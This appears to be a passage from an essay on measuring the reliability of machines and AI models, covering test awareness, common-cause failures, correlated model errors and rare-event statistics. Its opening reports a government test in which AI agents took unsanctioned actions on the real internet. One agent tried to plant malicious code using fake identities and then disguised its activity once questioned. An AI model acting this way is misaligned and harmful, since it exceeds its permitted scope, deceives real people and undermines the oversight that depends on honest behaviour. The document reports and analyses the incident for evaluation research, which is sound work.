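A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. This makes it hard to interpret a recent incident at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the simulation and took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

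| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real harm.

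Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs, but this is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and materials that later agents found and used, and most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity. The conditions were also unusual:

- AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the internet.
- It had switched off the developers' filters against misuse for hacking.
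- Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone.
- In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going outside its limits.

The faulty instructions don't fully explain this behaviour, since agents also did it in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. Still, the public doesn't get the models in this configuration, and AISI says there is no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests.

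AISI also can't be sure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and describes the evidence so far as mixed. The incident is much more alarming if the agent knew that the maintainer was real, because deceiving someone it took for a character in the exercise may be little evidence of how it would treat someone it believed was real. Believing it was only a test would not have made the code harmless, though, since the maintainer was a real person.

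When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look innocent, so its behaviour changed in response to scrutiny, at least in this one case. No monitor was following the runs as they happened. AISI's security team noticed the activity three days after the first unsanctioned action, and only because of unusual network traffic. The incident can't provide a value for *w* − *u* because there was no matching set of runs in which the agents knew that somebody was watching live.

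### Running the same moment twice

Researchers can measure the effect of being observed more directly in a language model than in a person. They can't return a nurse to the same moment without the auditor, but they can save a model's conversation up to the point of a decision, make two copies, and change one detail in one of them, such as a sentence about who will read the answer. When the model responds to one copy, it has no memory of the other unless someone supplies it.

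Each copy needs many runs, because models can give different answers to identical inputs. Suppose the model misbehaves in 40 of 1,000 runs with the original and 20 of 1,000 with the sentence added. The difference is 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 3.5. Since everything else was the same, only the added sentence or chance can explain the difference. The hand-washing studies needed three separate comparisons to come close to isolating a cause this well.

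This measures the effect of one sentence, which may differ from the effect of being watched. A statement that nobody will read the answer would be odd in a real conversation, so a model might treat it as a sign of a test. It is safer to replay conversations from real use unchanged and compare the results with those from an ordinary test.

One can also put an upper limit on the size of the effect without knowing what the model recognises. If the best possible detector, given an equal mix of test inputs and real ones, can tell which are which 55% of the time, no behaviour can be more than 10 percentage points more common in real use than in tests. A larger gap would allow a better detector, which would guess "real" whenever the model misbehaved and "test" otherwise. With a gap of 20 points, for example, that detector would be right 60% of the time.

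A tester can never know that a detector is the best possible one, and a model may respond to clues that the detector misses. The limit is also too loose for rare disasters, because it allows a model that does something terrible in one test in 10,000 to do it in nearly one real case in ten.

Replaying works best when only one answer matters, as when a model advises a nurse about a patient, because the saved conversation contains everything the model would have seen in use. It works less well for an agent that acts over several hours. After the agent's first action that differs from the record, the record no longer shows what would have happened next, so the researcher has to simulate the replies of websites, tools and people. Each simulated reply is another chance for the agent to detect that something is wrong.

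Testers can let the agent act in the real world instead of a simulation, but that is how AISI's agents came to target real people. AISI now plans to tighten controls on internet access in a way meant to keep its tests realistic. This should make the tests safer, but an agent that finds most of the internet blocked has one more clue that it is in a test.

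## What happens when every copy of a machine makes the same mistake?

Developers can copy a language model exactly, so a researcher who tests one copy learns about all of them. But a fault in one copy is also in all the others. In a common-cause failure, many units fail at the same time for one shared reason. For example, the San Francisco power cut left many of Waymo's cars waiting for help. Consistency makes these failures more likely, because if a machine always responds to a situation in the same wrong way, every copy in that situation will fail.

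Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that a spare copy of a program gives no guarantee against a design fault. But the copies fail together only if they all encounter the conditions that trigger the fault. The paper cites records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software on loosely linked machines. The system survived 82% of software failures, because many faults appeared only when a machine was in a particular state, and the two machines were often in different states.

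### The same average with a different spread

Suppose a city has 1,000 driverless cars, each with a 2% chance of failing in a storm. If they fail independently, 20 will fail on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 4.4, and the chance that more than 40 fail is below one in 10,000. If the cars are identical and all meet the same trigger, there is a 98% chance that none fail and a 2% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is still 20, but the standard deviation is 1,000 × √(0.02 × 0.98) = 140.

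A city with 40 tow trucks could handle almost any storm if the cars failed independently. If the cars were identical, none would need towing in 49 storms out of 50, but 1,000 would be stranded in the other.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 cars, each with a 2% chance of failing in a storm, and each failure costs $10,000. The expected cost is $200,000 per storm, whether the cars fail independently or are identical and all fail together. A reserve of $400,000 would nearly always be enough for the independent cars, but the identical ones would require $10 million. Insurers usually reduce their risk by covering more units. With 100,000 independent cars, the standard deviation of the total cost would be only about 2% of the average. With identical cars, it would be seven times the average, however many the insurer covered.

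Most real fleets fall somewhere between these extremes. If the correlation between any two units' failures is *ρ*, the standard deviation for *n* units that each fail with probability *p* is

√(*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)).

Even a correlation of 0.01 would raise the standard deviation for the 1,000 cars from 4.4 to about 15.

A short record is also misleading when machines fail at the same time. The identical fleet would have an 82% chance of getting through its first ten storms without a failure, so it would probably look perfect. The independent fleet would have about 200 failures in ten storms and look much worse, although both fleets have the same failure rate.

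### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

Falcon, made by the security company CrowdStrike, monitors computers for signs of an attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how an update to its detection rules crashed Windows computers around the world:

1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a version of Falcon with a new type of detection rule. The definition of this type listed 21 fields to check, but Falcon supplied only 20 values.
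2. Testing didn't reveal the mismatch, because the test rules had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so Falcon never needed the missing value. The first rules that CrowdStrike sent to customers also had a wildcard there.
3. On July 19, CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which required a specific match in the 21st field. An automatic check approved them because it assumed that Falcon would supply 21 values.
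4. The next time Windows notified Falcon of communication between programs, Falcon tried to read the 21st value and went past the end of the list in memory. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so this error crashed the whole computer.

More than 8 million Windows systems got stuck in a restart loop, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The trigger was an ordinary event, so differences between the computers gave little protection. Several earlier sets of rules had worked, but that didn't show whether a rule that used the 21st field would work.

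CrowdStrike did not release these rules in stages, though it now does so with new rules. If it had sent them to 1% of the computers first and waited, it might have crashed about 80,000 of them instead of 8 million.

### The Airbus recall of November 2025

On October 30, 2025, an Airbus A320 briefly pitched down without a command from the pilots. Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* identifies it as probably a JetBlue flight from Cancun to Newark. The autopilot stayed on, the plane lost a little height, and the rest of the flight was uneventful.

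Airbus's preliminary assessment pointed to one of the computers that control the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose. Airbus (2025) said that intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the flight controls. High-energy particles can do this by changing a 0 to a 1 in a computer's memory. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) calls the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". EASA warns that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could put more load on the aircraft than its structure can bear.

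The affected version of the computer was ELAC B L104. On November 28, EASA ordered airlines to replace or modify it before each aircraft's next flight, generally by installing version L103+. EASA allowed up to three flights without passengers to get an aircraft to a place where this could be done. Operators of some 6,000 aircraft spent the weekend making the changes, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025).

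Unlike Falcon's faulty rule, radiation wouldn't make every copy fail at the same moment, because each particle strikes one aircraft. But a solar storm could raise the risk for every aircraft at once. Suppose each of 1,000 aircraft has a 1% chance of a malfunction on nine days out of ten, and an 11% chance on the tenth. The average is still 20 malfunctions a day, but the standard deviation is about 30, even though the aircraft fail independently on any given day.

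The recall also shows that a shared fault can put a whole fleet out of service after only one copy has failed. If an airline found one pilot unfit to fly, it would not normally have to ground the others.

### Programs written by different people

One possible defence is to have several teams write the same software separately, then use the majority result. If three programs each fail independently in one of every 1,000 cases, two or more will fail together in about three cases in a million.

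Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked students at two universities to write an anti-missile program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They gave the students the same specification and told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million random cases.

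Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed in less than 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, when about 126 would be expected if their failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero.

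A mathematical model by Eckhardt and Lee explains why programs written separately can still fail together. Suppose 90% of cases are so easy that no program fails, and the other 10% are hard enough that each program has an independent 10% chance of failing. Each program then fails in 1% of all cases. If the failures were independent overall, two programs would both fail in one case in 10,000. But because both programs fail only on the hard cases, they both fail in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all cases, or one in 1,000.

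Knight and Leveson's own data show that diversity helps, though some readers took their result to mean that it is useless. In *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk* (2014), Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues paired programs from the two universities and counted a failure only when both programs failed. The pairs failed about 64 times less often than the average single program, but 30 times more often than they would have if the programs failed independently.

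AI has made it much cheaper to produce many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI agents wrote in three languages. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. The ratio is smaller than for the students, but this is weak evidence that AI programs are more diverse, because the 13 Pascal programs alone had 419 joint failures, where independence predicted fewer than three.

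Having the programs vote in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. No group failed more than 419 times, and the groups that failed averaged about 416 failures. This suggests that voting removed most individual mistakes but left a shared one. Many of the programs wrongly used the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which can be a different circle.

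In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs that twelve language models wrote for 224 problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, but only 24% when the same model wrote all five.

They also found that programs failed together more on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. Their score for joint failure rose from 2.04 on ordinary inputs to 3.39 on edge cases. However, this score grows with the number of tests, and there were about twice as many edge-case tests. With that difference accounted for, the correlation between two programs' failures rises only from roughly 0.68 to 0.77. A second program is still least useful as a check on the unusual cases where people would most want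 one.

### Language models that agree on wrong answers

Language models from different companies might seem more independent than copies of one model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. They looked at how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong:

| Collection | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
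|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend among 130 models.

Random choice is a low standard of comparison, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People who took the same test would also agree on wrong answers more often than chance, but Kim and colleagues didn't measure how much more often. Some apparent errors may also be mistakes in the answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 models it tested got wrong, and the key is probably wrong for at least some of them.

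As models improve, they can make fewer shared errors but agree more often when both are wrong. If two models are both wrong on 20% of questions and agree on 60% of those, they give the same wrong answer on 12% of all questions. If they improve until both are wrong on only 5%, but agree on 90% of those, that figure falls to 4.5%. However, comparing their answers now reveals a disagreement on only 10% of the questions both get wrong, down from 40%.

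A vote among models helps less when they make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. If 15 models were each right only 70% of the time but made independent mistakes, a majority would be right about 95% of the time.

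Shared judgements can also affect one person repeatedly. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. Random ranking would have left only about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) without one. Some of this agreement is presumably correct, since a clearly unqualified applicant should do badly everywhere. But if one firm's model misjudges an applicant, the next firm's model is more likely to misjudge them too.

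### One repair can reach every copy

A repair can be copied to every machine as easily as a fault, as with Waymo's software updates. Airlines could start changing the software on thousands of A320s within hours of EASA's order, far faster than they could retrain thousands of pilots.

This works well when the first failure comes before the others and does little damage, as on the JetBlue flight, but much less well when all the copies meet the trigger at once. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that customers got many computers running again within hours. The company's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) puts recovery at over 97% after five days and about 99% after ten. A computer that keeps crashing as it starts may be unable to download a repair, in which case someone has to fix it by hand.

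CrowdStrike's ability to update every copy quickly also let it spread the fault. Releasing updates in stages reduces this risk but delays useful repairs. For security software, the delay can leave computers open to a new kind of attack.

### People fail together too

People can share mistakes too. Knight and Leveson's programmers worked separately but still made many of the same ones. In incidents before the crash of Air France flight 447, airline crews who lost reliable speed readings also tended to dismiss the stall warning as false. People can come to share a false belief through common training or by trusting each other.

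People can also fail together when one person's action gives others a reason to do the same. In a bank run, each withdrawal leaves less money for the remaining customers, which gives them more reason to withdraw too. A bank that could easily repay one customer in 50 may collapse if they all ask for their money at once.

People are rarely as alike as copies of a program. When Boeing 747 pilots faced unexpected emergencies in a simulator, their responses varied widely. This variation makes any one pilot less dependable, but it can be an advantage across a fleet because every pilot is less likely to respond in the same wrong way.

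### Making machines different on purpose

Designers can make programs different, for instance by requiring teams to use different programming languages or methods. Airbus did this for the A320's flight-control software. Boeing decided against it for the 777 and used different processors instead. Keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which helps them catch errors in the requirements. Boeing's objection was reasonable, since separate programs offer little protection if they all correctly follow the same wrong specification.

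Using different programs for the same task is easier where there is a safe response when they disagree. Swedish railways ran two different programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and turned the lights red if the results differed. This catches a mistake by either program unless both make the same one.

A city could also run different software in different cars, without voting. Suppose half of the 1,000 cars use one program and half use another, and each program has an independent 2% chance of failing in a storm. The average is still 20 failed cars, but the standard deviation falls from 140 to 99. The chance of losing all 1,000 cars falls from 2% to 0.04%, while the chance of losing at least 500 rises from 2% to almost 4%. The city is better off if it can cope with 500 stranded cars but not 1,000, and worse off if 500 are enough to block the ambulances. If the two programs share some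 faults, as the experiments suggest they would, the chance of losing every car will be higher than 0.04%.

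## How much evidence would establish reliability in rare events?

A city can plan for its driverless cars to fail in 2% of storms only if somebody has measured that rate. When identical cars all fail together, each storm counts as one trial, no matter how many cars are out in it. If the cars have driven through 30 storms without failing, how high could their failure rate still be?

### The rule of three

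Let *p* be the chance of failure in each storm. If the storms are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A high *p* would make a perfect record unlikely, so statisticians find the value of *p* at which the record would have had only a 5% chance, and use it as an upper limit:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

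*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 30 good storms, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 10%. The city would need 150 good storms in a row to lower the bound to 2%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30. A surgeon who has never seen a certain complication in 100 operations can't rule out a rate of 3%.

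The bound is the highest rate that fits the record reasonably well, and the true rate may be far lower. Suppose a new operation has had no deaths in 100 patients, and an old one has had 10 in 1,000. The new operation would look three times as dangerous if we compared its upper bound of 3% with the old one's observed rate of 1%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that mixing methods like this produces incoherent comparisons.

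### 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

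More demanding questions require much more driving:

| Miles needed to... | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no worse than people's, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a rate like people's to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Detect a true improvement of 20% | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

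The second row follows from how much the number of deaths varies by chance. If deaths occur at random, the standard deviation of the count is about its square root, so estimating the death rate to within 20% with 95% confidence requires about 96 deaths (1.96/√96 = 0.2). At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that takes 8.8 billion miles of driving.

Waymo's 271 million miles are more than enough to compare injuries. They also nearly match the first figure for deaths, but that figure applies only if nobody dies, and its benchmark covers every kind of American road. A fleet with one death would need about 435 million miles to pass the same test, and one with two deaths would need about 580 million.

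The figure of 11 billion miles applies to a car that is only slightly better than people. If a fleet caused 80% fewer deaths, about 580 million miles would probably be enough to show that it was safer. Over that distance, human drivers would cause an average of 6.3 deaths and the fleet would cause 1.3. The fleet would have an 87% chance of causing no more than two.

The human benchmark also changes during a long test. Kalra and Paddock point out that the American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because vehicles improved. A 20-year test could therefore end by showing only that driverless cars were safer than human drivers had been when it began.

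### A billion hours

Airliners have to meet a much stricter standard, usually less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for each critical system. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that this isn't excessive. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure of a given system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

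By the rule of three, a system would have to run for 3 billion hours without a failure to show that it fails no more than once per billion hours. That would take one computer about 340,000 years, or 10,000 computers 34 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli use an example that is ten times stricter, one failure per billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, the first failure would take over a million years to occur on average with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000.

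Speeding up the test helps only if the machine rarely makes decisions. Flight-control software may process ten inputs a second. If it processed one a day instead, and each test took a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's million years of testing would shrink to 16 months. Faster testing could help with a machine that rarely has to act, such as a reactor shutdown system, though somebody would still need to know the right response in every test.

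Fixing faults as they appear doesn't avoid the problem either. Littlewood and Strigini followed the testing of a military-style command and control system whose programmers fixed each fault they found. After 40 failures, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units of running time, and testing had already taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the average was 1,054 units, and testing had taken 70 times that long. The faults that cause failures most often are found first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A driverless fleet that learns from its mistakes will probably follow the same pattern, improving quickly in common situations and slowly in rare ones.

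### What earlier beliefs can add

Engineers don't start a test knowing nothing. They may know that a design is simple or that its developer has a good record, and Bayesian statistics is a way to combine such beliefs with test results. Littlewood and Strigini begin with an observer who has no useful beliefs and treats every failure rate *λ* as equally plausible. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the observer's probability density for *λ* is *t*₀*e*^(−*λt*₀). The chance of surviving another *t* hours at a given rate is *e*^(−*λt*), and averaging this over the possible rates gives

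*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and it would need a billion hours of failure-free testing to have an even chance of running for another billion.

An observer who starts with stronger beliefs in a system's reliability can reach a stronger conclusion, but mostly because of those beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini consider someone who wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a system has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without one. In their example, that person must have put the chance at 46% before the test, so the test added only four percentage points.

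The developer's record is one possible source of such confidence. If a method has produced *n* systems and all of them met the requirement, an observer with no prior knowledge should put the probability that the next one will meet it at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that probability is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the eleventh system falls short. Even this estimate assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

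Even an observer who claims to know nothing has to choose a starting belief. After 100 trials without a failure, two common ways of representing ignorance give estimated failure rates of about 1% and 0.5%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) therefore argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that people should use the information they have and state it openly. That seems right, as long as readers can see how much of the conclusion came from the test.

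Prior evidence helps most when part of a system is very simple. *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2009) discusses the Sizewell B nuclear plant in England, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and its designers had to show that it fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it may have no design faults. If there is a 1% chance that it has a design fault, both systems will fail together at most once in 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 demands, leaving aside failures from worn-out parts.

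Multiplying the probabilities is valid here because whether the simple system contains a design fault doesn't depend on which emergency occurs. It wasn't valid for Knight and Leveson's separately written programs, which tended to fail on the same hard cases. The calculation is also conservative, because it assumes that a faulty simple system would always fail when the complex one did.

This works for a reactor because shutting down is a simple response that is nearly always safe. Software that has to interpret a police officer's gestures is too complicated for anyone to claim that it is probably perfect. Even a mathematical proof applies only to a formal description of the machine and its surroundings, so it does not cover emergencies that the description leaves out.

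Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, still thought the basic message of their paper from twenty years earlier was valid. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, but the main doubt is then whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that judges the test results is correct. They would now put more weight on how confident people can be in a claim, and on the probability that a system has no faults. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, since that depends on the system and the evidence. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter, and the protection system of a newly proposed British reactor was to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a limit a hundred times lower than Sizewell B's.

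### One kind of emergency at a time

Some engineers reject statistical estimates of software reliability. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) imagine a program that can't handle February 29. If it starts on March 1, 2016, it will run without failure for 35,040 hours, through the end of February 28, 2020, and fail the next day. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues more moderately that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in all such cases.

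For the leap-year program, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of one failure per 11,680 hours. The program fails about once every 35,000 hours, so the bound was correct, but it was useless to anyone who needed the program on February 29. The relevant exposure was the number of leap days the program had run through, which was zero. The example is a strong objection to counting hours, but a much weaker one to counting relevant cases.

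The record of driverless cars also looks much shorter when it is counted in emergencies instead of miles. If a kind of emergency occurs once in ten million miles, 271 million miles contain about 27 instances. Even if the cars handled all 27 correctly, the upper bound on their failure rate in that emergency would be about 10%. Showing that they fail less than 1% of the time would take about 300 instances without a failure, or 3 billion miles. Waymo's cars added 50 million miles in the three months of spring 2026, and at that rate they would need more than 13 further years to reach 3 billion.

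Pooling different kinds of emergency provides more data, but only about the average failure rate across them. A fleet that met 100 kinds of emergency, 27 times each, and never failed would have 2,700 successes and an upper bound of 0.11% on its average failure rate. It could still have a 10% failure rate in one kind, because it would have a 6% chance of getting through all 27 instances by luck. With 100 kinds, some such luck would be unsurprising.

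Even 27 instances may overstate the evidence. If 20 of them happened on one night at one closed road, they show how the cars handle that closure but little about other closures.

### New software and new cities

Daniels and Tudor point out that a strict test must restart whenever the software changes, unless engineers can show that the earlier results still hold. This matters for a fleet whose software changes frequently. If the latest version has driven only 20 million of the 271 million miles, it has probably encountered the emergency about twice. Handling it successfully both times would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%.

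Discarding all the earlier evidence seems too strict, because most of the software may be unchanged, but it is hard to say how much that evidence should count. If each earlier instance counted as a tenth of a new one, the 27 successes would count as 4.5, and the upper bound would be 49%. A discount that large may be reasonable because, as Littlewood and Strigini explain, a bad repair can do unlimited harm, and in some large systems repairs eventually become as likely to make things worse as better.

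Moving a self-driving car to a new city changes how often it meets each situation, even if its software stays the same. Suppose a car fails once per million miles in clear weather and ten times per million in fog. It fails 1.09 times per million miles in a city where 1% of its driving is in fog, and 2.8 times where 20% is. An engineer who knew the two rates and the local weather could predict the increase. If the new city has snow and the old one had none, the engineer has no failure rate for snow to use in the calculation. Daniels and Tudor cite the loss of an Ariane 5 rocket, in which software from the earlier Ariane 4 failed catastrophically under slightly different flight conditions.

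### How often will something new turn up?

Statisticians can estimate how often new kinds of situations will appear, even though there are no past instances of them to count. The mathematician I. J. Good published the method, now called the Good–Turing estimate, in 1953 and credited the main idea to Alan Turing.

Suppose a company logs 400 odd events and sorts them into kinds, of which 60 contain only one event. Take any event out of the log and ask whether its kind appears among the other 399. For those 60 events, the answer is no. So if each event took a turn at being the latest arrival, it would have been new in 60 cases out of 400. The chance that the next event is of a new kind is therefore about

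(number of kinds seen once)/(number of events) = 60/400 = 15%.

The method uses a log of past events to estimate how often new kinds of event will occur in total, but it can't predict what they will be. If many kinds have appeared only once, there are probably many more of similar rarity that haven't appeared yet. If every kind has appeared dozens of times, the log is probably nearly complete.

If the 400 events came from 40 million miles, the cars would meet a new kind of event about once every 670,000 miles. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would meet about six new kinds a week, though that number should fall as the log grows.

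The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- Each event is an independent draw from the same mixture of situations. A new city, a new season or a burst of related events would break this.
- The staff sort events consistently. If they describe each event in enough detail, all 400 are unique and the estimate is 100%. If they use only broad categories such as "weather", it may be zero.
- The log includes the events that the car failed to notice. A system that records only the situations it finds odd will miss the ones it confidently misread.
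- The sample is large enough. If 20 kinds appeared exactly twice, the 95% interval around the 15% would run from about 10% to 20%.

The designers may have foreseen a kind of event that is new to the log, so 15% is better treated as an estimate of unfamiliar events than of unforeseen ones.

The company would still need to know how well the cars handle new kinds of event, and the same log contains some evidence about this because every kind in it was once new. If the log has 120 kinds and the cars failed the first time they met 24 of them, they failed on 20% of first encounters. The chance that the next odd event is both new and mishandled would be 0.15 × 0.2 = 3%. This is probably as close as a record of ordinary use can come to measuring reliability in unforeseen situations. The estimate may be too optimistic, since the kinds that haven't turned up yet are generally rarer, and perhaps stranger,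 than those that have.

### Can anything replace waiting?

Engineers can simulate more floods in an afternoon than a fleet would meet in a decade. The safety standard ISO 21448 classifies situations as known or unknown, and as safe or unsafe. One purpose of simulation is to find the unknown, unsafe ones. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) use a language model to propose difficult scenarios for robots, a second model to criticise them, and a simulator to run them. The results guide the next round towards scenarios like those that caused trouble, or towards new ones.

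A failure in simulation is useful even if the simulator is crude, because engineers can check whether the real machine has the same fault. Successes are harder to interpret. If the simulator were perfect, a million successful runs would give an upper bound on the failure rate of three in a million. But if there is a 1% chance that the simulator leaves out something important, and the machine would then fail 10% of the time, that possibility alone adds 1,000 expected failures per million, and another billion simulated runs wouldn't reduce that number.

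Staged tests use the real machine, which removes some of this doubt. A company could hire actors to direct traffic at a closed junction and get 300 trials in a few weeks, instead of waiting for 3 billion miles of driving. The trials would need to vary the gestures, lighting and traffic, since 300 repetitions of one scene mainly test consistency. They would still cover only the variations that somebody thought of. If engineers prepare the machine for a known test, it may also do better there than on the road, much as the Boeing 747 pilots did better in emergencies they expected.

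Near misses provide more data from real use. If a software update reduces them from 200 to 100 over the same distance, the change is very unlikely to be due to chance. But crashes also fall by half only if the ratio of crashes to near misses stays the same. If the update removes mostly harmless near misses and that ratio triples, crashes rise by 50%. Near misses are therefore more useful for finding dangerous situations early than for estimating how many people a machine will hurt.

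Matched comparisons are meant to make the automated and human cases more alike. In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) compared crashes of 2,100 vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. They concluded that vehicles with automated driving were generally less likely to crash than human-driven ones in similar situations, but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk and about twice as likely when turning.

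These ratios can mislead because they come from crashes alone and don't account for how far each kind of vehicle drove in each condition. Suppose human drivers have 20 crashes at dusk and 980 in daylight, while driverless cars have 10 and 90 over the same miles in the same conditions. The odds that a crash happened at dusk are 10/90 for the driverless cars and 20/980 for the people, which is 5.4 times as high, even though the driverless cars had half as many crashes at dusk. A high ratio can mean that a machine is worse in a condition, or only that its advantage is smaller there. To tell which, researchers have to compare people and machines in matched situations and count safe outcomes as well as crashes.

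### Forecasting what a model will rarely do

A language model that gives no dangerous answers to 1,000 test questions could still have a failure rate of 0.3%, by the rule of three. At that rate, a billion questions would produce 3 million dangerous answers. But researchers can often estimate how likely the model was to give a dangerous answer before one appears, even when that probability is tiny. This allows a kind of extrapolation that would be impossible with cars.

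*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) estimated this probability for each question in a sample and studied how the highest values grew as the sample got larger. The growth was regular enough to extrapolate. For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a probability of *e*^(−20), or about two in a billion, and the riskiest of 1,000 has *e*^(−10), or about one in 22,000. The tenfold increase in the number of questions has halved the exponent. If this pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 questions will have a probability of *e*^(−5), or 0.7%, and the riskiest of 100,000 will have *e*^(−2.5), or 8%. This model would look almost perfectly safe in a test of 100 questions but would probably misbehave in wide use.

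Jones and colleagues found that, for behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry, these forecasts could work for up to a thousand times as many questions as they had tested. This improves on the rule of three, which uses only the fact that no failure occurred. The method still requires that the test questions resemble those users will ask and that the trend continues beyond the data, and researchers must name the behaviour they are looking for. It can therefore forecast rare failures that researchers have foreseen, but a new trick that users discover later could break the trend.

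### A fair trial against people

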